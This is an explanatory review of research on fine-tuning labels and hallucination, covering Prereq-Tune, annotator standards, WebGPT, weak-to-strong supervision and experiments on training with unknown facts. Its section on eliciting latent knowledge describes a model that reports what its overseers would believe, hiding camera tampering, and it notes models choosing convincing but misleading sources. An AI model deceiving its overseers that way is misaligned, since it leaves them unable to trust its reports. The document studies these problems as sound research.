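Liu and colleagues propose a method called Prereq-Tune, which keeps the facts and the answering behaviour in separate sets of weights. It uses LoRAs, which are small sets of added weights that a developer can train, freeze or remove without touching the original model. The first step breaks the fine-tuning answers into single statements, paraphrases each one several times and trains a "knowledge LoRA" on them. The second step freezes the knowledge LoRA and trains a "skill LoRA" on the actual task, such as writing biographies. If $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights, the two steps are

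$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{know}}} \mathcal{L}\left(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}};\ \text{statements}\right)$$

$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} \mathcal{L}\left(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\ \text{task answers}\right)$$

The developer then removes the knowledge LoRA and uses $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$. During the second step, the model already has every fact it needs, so training doesn't teach the skill LoRA to guess. The developer hopes the skill LoRA learns to express whatever knowledge the model has, and continues to do so with the base model's own knowledge.

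The facts can be fictional. Liu and colleagues invented people and gave different knowledge LoRAs different facts about them. For one such person, Avery Linwood, one LoRA might contain only the birth year and another only the birthplace. The correct biography then depends on which knowledge LoRA is in place, so the skill LoRA can't succeed by memorising answers.

They tested the method on Llama-3-8B. The first three columns give the percentage of claims or answers that were correct.

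| Training | Biographies | Medical summaries | Short questions | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 32.7 | 69.9 | 46.4 | 20.8 |
| SFT only on subjects the model is likely to know | 41.2 | 65.9 | 45.3 | 15.4 |
| Prereq-Tune's data without the first step | 15.4 | 64.4 | 45.0 | 20.6 |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3 | 74.4 | 47.9 | 16.0 |

The Prereq-Tune data for biographies and medical summaries was entirely fictitious. Training on this data without the knowledge step produced biographies less than half as accurate as those from ordinary SFT. With the knowledge step, accuracy was the highest in the table. Prereq-Tune's shorter biographies may explain part of its advantage over ordinary SFT, but it was still the most accurate when the researchers compared models that made similar numbers of claims.

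Another test supports their explanation. They trained two new knowledge LoRAs on conflicting facts about fictitious people. For example, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one set of facts and an architect in the other. With either knowledge LoRA in place, the model gave the matching answer to about 95 percent of questions about these people, although the skill LoRA had never been trained on them.

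These results don't support true labels as such, because the labels described invented people. But the labels did match what the model knew at that point in training, so the experiment supports the base-model standard's explanation of the problem. It suggests a different solution, in which the developer extends the model's knowledge to cover the label and doesn't have to test what the model knew beforehand. However, the final model doesn't keep the new facts, so a developer who needs them in the finished product has to leave them in the weights. The final model answered only 4 percent of questions about the invented people in its training data, compared with 58 percent for a model fine-tuned on them directly.

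In that case, it may help to teach the answering behaviour before the facts. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, first trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of invented countries, one with statements only and the other with the same facts in five forms, including questions and dialogue. They then trained both copies on the same statements about new capitals. Both could complete those statements almost perfectly. But when the prompt was a list entry such as "Capital of X:", the copy trained only on statements named none of the new capitals, and the other named 97.7 percent.

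The early practice worked even when its answers were wrong. A copy that had practised on capitals assigned to the wrong countries still named 64 percent of the new capitals in list form. Models can evidently learn how to respond to a form of question separately from the facts, and without true labels. Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li also suggests this. When they mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

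*RING* (2026) combines continued pretraining with SFT on the same documents. It builds 317,000 fine-tuning examples from the pretraining text, each of which trains the model to write out a relevant passage from memory before answering. It also trains on general tasks, such as mathematics and coding, without recalled passages, so the model learns not to recall a passage every time. If the pretraining step worked, the labels should be faithful to the documents and within the model's knowledge.

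Whichever order a developer chooses, users will ask about facts that nobody taught the model, and true labels don't train it to abstain. Liu and colleagues train abstention with more fictitious people. They leave some facts out of the knowledge LoRA and label the corresponding questions "I don't know", which is certain to be correct because the model can't have learned those facts anywhere else. Compared with training on real questions sorted by whether the model knew the answer, this barely changed the abstention rate on questions the model didn't know, from 85.3 to 85.6 percent. Mistaken abstentions on questions it did know fell from 35.5 to 33.6 percent, which is still about a third of them.

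## The case for labelling only what the annotator knows

Every label depends on some person or model judging that an answer is correct, and the label deserves no more trust than that judgement. Under the annotator standard, annotators therefore give an answer only if they know it or have checked it.

The standard is also the easiest of the three to apply, because annotators can usually tell whether they know something but can't see what a model knows. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had no way to infer the beliefs of InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, so they measured whether its statements were true instead of whether it was honest.

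### Answers that sound right

Suppose an annotator knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and would guess a third of the others correctly. If the annotator must answer every question, 20 labels will be false, and training will reinforce them along with the true ones. An annotator who abstains on the 30 unfamiliar questions gives up 10 correct guesses but can explain the basis for every remaining answer.

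The same problem arises when annotators rate answers instead of writing them. A rater who can't tell whether an answer is true has to judge it on something else, such as its fluency or confidence. According to The Decoder, Schulman said in his 2023 talk that training on human approval rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labellers were finding it very hard to keep up with the models.

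Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed how badly such ratings can mislead. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than the base models, and sometimes worse.

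One of their examples is a question about two reinforcement learning algorithms. The fine-tuned model's answer is laid out like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content is wrong throughout. A rater who knew nothing about reinforcement learning could easily have approved it. Under the annotator standard, that rater would have declined to judge.

### What annotators' instructions ask for

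InstructGPT's annotators did not work to this standard. About 40 contractors wrote answers for a fine-tuning set of roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to other prompts. The instructions for the final evaluation used a ground-truth standard, defining a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user.

The instructions include a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A good answer rejects the premise, and "It's not totally clear" is unacceptable. That reply would be honest from someone who had no idea, but it is misleading from someone who knows she never went to jail. However, the instructions printed in the paper give no procedure for claims the contractor can't check.

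When contractors labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and reversed this order only for the final evaluation. This gave contractors a reason to answer even when they were unsure. Ouyang and colleagues were exploring refusals as a way to give truthfulness more weight in training, but they worried that models would start refusing harmless requests. Putting helpfulness first may have had a modest effect on factual accuracy, since only about 12 percent of customers' prompts were open questions and nearly half asked the model to generate text such as a story.

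Contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Their agreement doesn't show that they were right, because several people can believe the same convincing falsehood.

### Citing sources

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) came closer to the annotator standard in *WebGPT*. They gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser and trained it to collect quotations from web pages, then write an answer that cites them. Contractors who compared answers judged whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable source backed it up or that it was common knowledge. They did not have to research whether the claim was true, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective. In the final rating, the first consideration was whether an answer contained unsupported information, ahead of whether it addressed the question.

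Citations let annotators vouch for many more claims. A contractor who has never heard of the Han Solo film can quickly confirm that a quoted page gives its title as *Solo*. Longer answers still take a while to write or check. Each comparison of two answers took contractors about 10 minutes, and each demonstration, in which they used the browser to answer a question, took about 15. Nakano and colleagues argue that annotators also rate more consistently when they judge whether a source supports a claim than when they judge whether the claim is true. Their contractors agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, the same rate as InstructGPT's, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

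The browser also reduced the imitation gap. The researchers designed it to show contractors giving demonstrations essentially the same information the model would see, so the labels depended less on knowledge the model lacked.

A supported claim can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75 percent of the best model's answers were true. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, the model answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. That answer was based on an unreliable source, so a contractor could have caught the error only by questioning the source.

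OpenAI expected citations to become less useful as models improved, because a sufficiently capable model would pick sources that people find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence. OpenAI already saw signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. With a more capable model, the annotator would again be approving answers because they sound right, and the citations would make them sound more convincing. One proposed remedy is debate, in which models find evidence both for and against a claim.

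### When the model knows more than the annotator

An annotator who knows less than the model can teach it to over-refuse. More seriously, the model may learn to report what its annotators would believe, even where it knows better. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault's defences. Its predictor takes a camera's view of the room and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The owner approves plans whose predicted video looks good. But some plans are too complicated for the owner to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering.

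The owner would therefore like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is really there. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a "reporter", a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. People can't reliably label the complicated cases, so they train the reporter only on simple ones where they are confident of the answer, and hope it will answer honestly in the rest.

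Two very different reporters would have the same loss in this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for example, the translator might search those points for the diamond and report that it is in a thief's bag. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the planned actions. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the translator reports that it is gone, while the simulator reports that it is there. In the training cases people can see everything that matters, so the two always agree.

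The same reasoning applies to factual labels. Suppose a model knows that the Han Solo film is called *Solo*. The table shows what each kind of reporter would answer, depending on what the annotator knows.

| Annotator | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows the title | "Solo" | "Solo" | "Solo" |
| is mistaken | "The Kessel Run" | "Solo" | "The Kessel Run" |
| knows that they don't know | "I don't know" | "Solo" | "I don't know" |

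The simulator matches the label every time. Christiano and colleagues point out that human mistakes give the simulator an advantage in training, and the last row shows that honest abstentions do too. If an annotator writes "I don't know" on questions that the model can answer, training penalises the model for reporting what it knows. This is a strong reason to leave such questions out of the training set, as Christiano and colleagues do, rather than label them with abstentions.

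Leaving them out removes the simulator's advantage but doesn't favour the translator. Researchers have looked for an extra training term that would. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the predictor's internal state. This is meant to count against a simulator, whose answers depend only on what a person would see. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary with the predictor's state without revealing what the predictor knows.

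This is a worst-case analysis. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a model would learn to translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. They argue only that the labels don't guarantee it, so their argument doesn't show what models do in practice.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by using a small model in place of the human annotator. They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

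$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the copy trained on correct labels 90, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would also score 60 percent and recover none of it.

The students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, a GPT-4 model with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors to more than 40 percent when the two models were close in size. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students recovered only about 10 percent. This last result is discouraging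 for oversight because reward models have to make that kind of prediction.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Finding that point requires correct labels, so a developer with only the supervisor's labels couldn't find it. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly.

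To counter this, they changed the target so that the student could trust its own judgement over the supervisor's:

$$\text{target}(x) = (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x)$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the probability that the supervisor gives to an answer, and $\hat{f}(x)$ is the student's current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 early in training, after which the supervisor's label makes up only a quarter of the target. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, training on this target raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

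This target is, in effect, a compromise between the annotator's boundary and the model's. It works only when a question has a few possible answers and the developer knows roughly how common each one is, so it doesn't work for open questions such as the title of a film.

Another of their experiments comes close to testing the annotator standard directly. They trained students on only the 5 to 20 percent of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the supervisor's labels were only around 60 percent accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70 to 80 percent. Evidently, a strong student can also learn from the labels a fairly good supervisor is unsure about. The finding may not carry over to open factual questions, though, because a guess at a film's title is almost always wrong, whereas a guess between two options is right half the time.

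Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human annotators. First, large models learn from so much human writing that they may predict people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but that trend could reverse with human supervisors. Second, the students' pretraining data probably included people performing similar tasks, which would make the right behaviour easier to bring out. An experiment with image models avoided the second problem because the student had learned from unlabelled pictures. It still reached 64.2 percent accuracy with a supervisor that scored 56.6 percent, recovering about 42 percent of the gap.

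Later theoretical work supports parts of this account. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on a student's classification errors. The bounds show that the supervisor must generalise well and be well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student overfit the supervisor's labels. The need for calibration favours annotators who know the limits of their own knowledge. For tasks that involve predicting a number, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree.

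### Learning from easier questions

A developer who leaves out every question the annotators can't answer will be left with the easier ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) measured how much this hurts performance. They gave models correctly labelled easy questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge, then tested them on hard ones. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps.

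They compared the results with those of the same model given no examples and given hard ones. Easy examples usually provided 70 to 100 percent of the benefit of hard examples. Most of these results come from Llama 2 70B with about ten examples in its prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning on 160 examples produced similar results on three of the four question sets, but worse results on mathematical word problems.

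Easy questions can even be the better choice, because hard ones are expensive to label and annotators get more of them wrong. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people with or studying for PhDs can get up to 40 percent of some specialised physics problems wrong. When the researchers assumed that a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also did better on a set of school and college science questions when 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard ones were wrong.

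The researchers' explanation is that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. The benefit shrinks as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the questions grows. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples provided 74 percent of the benefit of college-level ones, and third-grade examples provided 57 percent. The researchers could test only questions that people had already answered reliably, so the results may not extend to problems that nobody can solve.

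Burns and colleagues got a less encouraging result with chess. They fine-tuned models on up to 50,000 easy puzzles with correct solutions and tested them on very hard ones. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. The amount of training may explain the difference. Ten examples, or even 160, may show a model what to do without changing it much, while tens of thousands of easy puzzles may teach it to play as if every puzzle were easy.

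On balance, these studies suggest that the annotator standard has smaller drawbacks than it first seems. Annotators don't have to know every fact that a model will state, so long as they can supply good examples of the task and the model already has the knowledge. But nearly all the tasks offered a fixed set of answers, and none of the tests measured whether models learned when to abstain. The lack of abstention tests matters because the annotator standard supplies abstentions only on questions that annotators can't answer, so a developer who leaves out those questions removes every abstention. Relabelling could replace these with abstentions on questions that the annotators can answer and the model can't.

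### When a stronger model writes the labels

The annotator is now often a stronger model that knows more than the student model being trained. Such an annotator can follow the annotator standard perfectly and still write labels that the student could not have produced, which is why Schulman expected small models trained on ChatGPT's answers to hallucinate more.

Gudibande and colleagues provide some evidence from models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Their main training set combined about 50,000 conversations users had shared online with tens of thousands of other ChatGPT answers. Adding more of this data did not improve accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge about subjects in Wikipedia, and eventually lowered it. Using a larger base model helped far more. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. They argue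 that this is to be expected, because the fine-tuning data was about a thousandth the size of the pretraining data and could not make up for everything ChatGPT had learned.

This fits Schulman's prediction but doesn't confirm it. Gudibande and colleagues measured accuracy, not fabrication, and did not train a comparison model on answers limited to what the student already knew. They attribute the decline in accuracy to the difference between chatty training conversations and the short answers that the tests require, which might be a simpler explanation.

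A narrower training set gave the opposite result. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Fine-tuning on these raised accuracy on the real Natural Questions test substantially, to near ChatGPT's own level. Some of the answers were probably new to the student, so labels from a better-informed annotator don't always reduce accuracy. But a single question and answer is a poor way to teach a fact, so most of the gain probably came from practice at using what the student already knew to answer such questions.

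A stronger model's labels also raise the original question of who can vouch for them. ChatGPT made factual errors, and the crowdworkers' ratings show that people don't reliably notice errors in a confident, well-organised answer. A developer can have the stronger model cite its sources and ask people to check them, as in WebGPT. This makes the labels more likely to be true, but only testing the student can show whether it knows enough to give those answers.

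## Does training on facts a model lacks increase its errors?

Schulman's prediction is hard to test with ordinary fine-tuning data, because labels from a better-informed annotator differ from other labels in style and length as well as in how much of their content the model knows. A cleaner test keeps the type of question and the number of examples fixed and changes only the share of facts the model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on PaLM 2-S. Kaplan and colleagues have since rebuilt it and also found that unknown facts cause forgetting.

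### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

The questions came from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the entry linking Paris to France became "Where is Paris located?" The model had to answer from memory. Training and the main test used the same 12 relations, such as birthplaces, spouses and capitals, but no subject or answer appeared in both, so the model couldn't learn the answer to a test question during fine-tuning.

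To find out what the base model already knew, the researchers gave it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded one greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. This made 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total. They sorted the facts into four categories and called the method SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

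| Category | Model's answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but some sampled answers are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
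| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

On the Toledo District question, the model sometimes answered Belmopan, the capital of Belize. It placed Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never in Hubbard County.

The researchers then built fine-tuning sets of 6,142 examples each, with the share of Unknown facts ranging from 0% to 100%. They trained the model on each set for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point it reproduced every label. They also reported results with early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that scores best on a separate set of questions. That version usually appeared after 5 to 10 epochs.

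### Learned slowly, harmful once learned

Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, however long the training lasted. Because each training set had a fixed size, every Unknown example replaced a known one, so the drop could have come from having fewer known examples. To test this, the researchers removed the Unknown examples from each set and retrained the model on the rest.

With early stopping, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained on the complete sets had become much less accurate, with larger losses for sets that contained more Unknown examples. Models trained only on the known examples lost very little accuracy over the same number of epochs, so long training alone doesn't explain the drop.

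This pattern arose because the model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, it could reproduce most of the known labels but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, so most of the Unknown examples had not yet had their effect.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear model, fitted to results from every dataset after every epoch:

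$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples whose labels the model can now reproduce. Accuracy is a percentage of all test questions. The formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$).

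Suppose half of a dataset is known and half Unknown. Once the model has learned the known half but none of the Unknown half, the formula gives

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 = 40.6$$

When it has learned the Unknown half as well, the formula gives

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4$$

In the experiment, the model trained on a dataset with this composition had an accuracy of 43.0 percent with early stopping and 38.8 percent after 50 epochs. The formula's predictions are more than two points too low at both stages, but it predicts the size of the drop almost exactly. The drop of 4.2 points means about 440 fewer correct answers on the 10,481 test questions.

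Early stopping protects factual recall only if the developer measures factual recall. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on their contractors' answers, the model began to overfit after one epoch, judging by its loss on held-out examples. They trained it for 16 epochs because the extra training improved human ratings. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that the best stopping point may differ between tasks in the same dataset.

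### Damage to other kinds of question

A model trained on Unknown birthplaces might become worse only at birthplaces. To check, the researchers set aside seven relations that never appeared in training, including founders, authors and owners. They excluded relations too close to those in the training data, such as place of death, which might draw on the same knowledge as place of birth.

The pattern was the same on the new relations, but weaker. The fitted formula was

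$$\text{accuracy} = 36.2 + 3.2\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 3.0\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.95. In the half-and-half example, learning the Unknown half costs 1.5 points on these relations, compared with about 4 on the relations used in training. The largest drops in the experiment were about 6 points and 14 points respectively.

Training a model on a fact it lacks, such as the answer to "Where is Benedict located?", can make it worse at naming the founder of a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned a general tendency to give answers it has no basis for. General damage to its stored facts could also explain the effect.

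### Facts the model half knows

The researchers tested whether HighlyKnown facts are the best to train on, as one might expect if Unknown facts are the worst. They trained models on sets of equal size, each drawn from a single category, and on one set that kept the natural mix of all four. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

| Training facts | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown questions, 50 epochs |
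|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best results overall. It improved accuracy on test questions that the model had previously got right only some of the time, with almost no loss on those it had reliably got right. Using only HighlyKnown facts does not train the model to recall facts it gets right only sometimes.

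A developer who applies the base-model standard by keeping only the facts a model knows best will therefore discard some of the most useful examples. With early stopping, the natural mix also did as well as MaybeKnown facts, even though more than a third of the mix was Unknown. So a developer who can stop training at the right time may gain little from filtering.

The Unknown row shows the damage most clearly. Before fine-tuning, every greedy answer to a HighlyKnown question was correct. After 50 epochs on Unknown facts, the model got 44 percent of those questions wrong, compared with about 4 percent with early stopping.

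### Changing the label to "I don't know"

The researchers also replaced the label of every Unknown example in the half-and-half dataset with "I don't know". With early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those answers right. The model trained on the original labels answered every question and got 43.0 percent right.

Comparing 61.8 with 43.0 makes relabelling look better than it is, because the two percentages are shares of different numbers of questions. Multiplying the share answered by the accuracy on those answers gives the share of all questions answered correctly.

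| Labels for Unknown facts | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Correct answer | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers and 7 correct ones per 100 questions. If an abstention counts as neutral, relabelling is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is true of most uses of a factual assistant, though perhaps not of a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers.

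The model abstained on 41 percent of test questions, although only 33 percent were Unknown by the SliCK test. Some of this over-refusal may have occurred because half the training labels were abstentions. Using fewer abstention labels might have preserved more correct answers.

Gekhman and colleagues note that accuracy on the answered questions was the same after 50 epochs as with early stopping, and conclude that relabelling reduces overfitting. It doesn't remove overfitting altogether, since the model abstained more often after 50 epochs and correct answers therefore fell from 36.3 to 34.4 percent of all questions.

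### Well-known and obscure facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, so studies with other designs are a useful check. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) compared fine-tuning on well-known facts with fine-tuning on obscure ones, using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and only true labels. They ranked facts by the subject's popularity on Wikipedia, assuming that popular subjects appear more often in pretraining text.

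Popular and obscure subjects might also have different kinds of answers, so one experiment used the same answers for both. Its training questions asked only for a subject's country, sport or occupation, and the answer was always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set asked about well-known subjects, such as the country of Chrysler or the occupation of Vanessa Angel, and the other about obscure ones, such as the occupation of Edwin Wallock. The test questions had other answers, so a model that had only learned to output "actor" would fail.

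The model trained on well-known subjects got 44.5 percent of the test questions right, and the one trained on obscure subjects got 37.4 percent. The gap was widest for less popular subjects. Training on obscure facts is therefore a poor way to prepare a model for obscure questions, at least when the questions cover different facts from the training examples.

Ghosal and colleagues trained these models with early stopping, tuned separately for each dataset. Their result is consistent with that of Gekhman and colleagues, who found that, with early stopping, adding Unknown examples to a fixed set of known ones did little harm. Replacing MaybeKnown examples with Unknown ones lowered accuracy from 43.6 percent to 37.5 percent, a gap close to the one Ghosal and colleagues found.

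Some evidence suggests that adding unfamiliar facts can lower accuracy even with early stopping. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Llama-2-7B scored 61.4 percent after training on the half of the examples most familiar to it, 55.6 percent after training on the other half, and 58.8 percent after training on both. Adding the less familiar half therefore lowered the score by 2.6 points, even though it doubled the amount of training data.

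Ghosal and colleagues also trained a small model on artificial facts, to ensure that pretraining had covered all of them. The model could recall every fact in its original form, but fine-tuning it on the rarest facts left it about 10 points less accurate than fine-tuning it on the most common. The gap shrank with more pretraining. Labels can therefore do some harm even for facts the model has stored, if it has stored them weakly. This agrees with the poor results for WeaklyKnown facts and suggests that no sharp line separates safe labels from harmful ones.

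### True labels against the model's own mistakes

Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, found larger effects with multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. They fine-tuned Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. For each, they built three training sets of equal size. The first contained questions the base model already answered correctly. The second contained questions it got wrong, labelled with the correct answers. The third contained the same questions as the second, labelled with the model's own wrong answers.

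Models trained on questions they already answered correctly did best. Their average lead over models trained on correct answers they lacked was 11 points on test questions from the same source and almost 15 points on other questions, both in the same field and in different fields. Even training on the model's own wrong answers beat training on the correct ones, by 5 to 10 points.

However, a multiple-choice test can exaggerate the harm. A model always has a first choice, so the questions it "doesn't know" are those where that choice is wrong. If every training label contradicts the model's first choice, the model may learn to avoid that choice even when it is right. After training on such labels in medicine, Llama-2-7B answered 28.5 percent of new medical questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options. The errors may therefore come more from contradicting the model's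 first choices than from supplying facts it lacks.

In a follow-up, Ren and colleagues kept the correct labels but put the knowledge needed to answer each question into the prompt. The average score across three of the models rose from 35.6 to 42.8 percent, so the same answers did less harm when the model could work them out from the prompt, as it can in a summarising task. Labels that match the model's beliefs weren't always best either, since training sets that mixed correct answers with the model's own wrong ones often did better than sets containing only one kind.

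The truth of a label may still matter. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports that LLaMA-7B answered about 29 percent of questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, but only about 11 percent after training on answers shuffled among questions of the same type. Shuffled answers are both false and unrelated to what the model believes. When all the labels were true, the same model did best after training on known facts, worse after training on a mixture of known and unknown facts, and worst after training on unknown facts.

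All of these tests used short answers or fixed options. FLAME (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that unfamiliar training material can also encourage false claims in longer responses.

### New people and old ones

Researchers can usually only infer what a model learned in pretraining, but Zucchet and colleagues knew exactly what theirs had seen because they invented all of its training data. They pretrained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Recall fell further when the fine-tuning data included more new people.

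They also ran a comparison to separate the effect of new facts from that of further training. They pretrained a model on facts about 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared much more often than the rest, and it could recall only about half the facts about the less common people. Fine-tuning it on those less common people raised its accuracy on them to nearly 70 percent, without the rapid collapse caused by training on entirely new facts.

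The damage came later in the PaLM experiment than in the small model. Early stopping there came after roughly 240 to 480 steps of 128 examples each, and a model trained only on Unknown facts still answered 96 percent of HighlyKnown questions correctly. The small model had lost much of its recall after a similar number of steps. It is far smaller than PaLM and had learned only biographies, so new facts may have interfered more directly with old ones. Its early loss of recall is therefore weak evidence about how fast a large model would forget.

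### Forgetting or fabrication?

The experiments mostly measured lost recall. The table separates them by the kind of failure each could detect.

| Experiment | Comparison | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues, correct labels | Half-Unknown dataset, early stopping and 50 epochs | 43.0% correct, then 38.8% | Forgetting |
| Gekhman and colleagues, relabelled | Correct answers and "I don't know" for Unknown facts | Wrong answers fall from 57% to 22% | All wrong answers, including fabrication |
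| Ghosal and colleagues | Well-known and obscure subjects | 44.5% and 37.4% correct | Failure to recall |
| Ren and colleagues | Labels the model knows and labels it lacks | 11 to 15 points lower for labels it lacks | Failure to choose the correct option |
| Zucchet and colleagues, fine-tuning | New people and people already seen | Rapid loss of recall only with new people | Forgetting |
| Zucchet and colleagues, pretraining | People the model had never seen | Overconfident predictions | Fabrication |

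Schulman and Goldberg worried about fabrication, but only two rows of the table concern it, and neither shows that unknown labels increased it. The overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues found arose before any fine-tuning. The relabelling test shows that abstentions in the training data reduce wrong answers, but it does not show that correct answers to Unknown questions had made wrong answers more common.

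The design of these experiments left little room for fabrication to increase. PaLM 2-S, trained on the half-and-half dataset with correct labels, answered every test question, including the third of them that the base model didn't know. A model trained only on known facts would probably have done the same, since its labels included no examples of abstaining.

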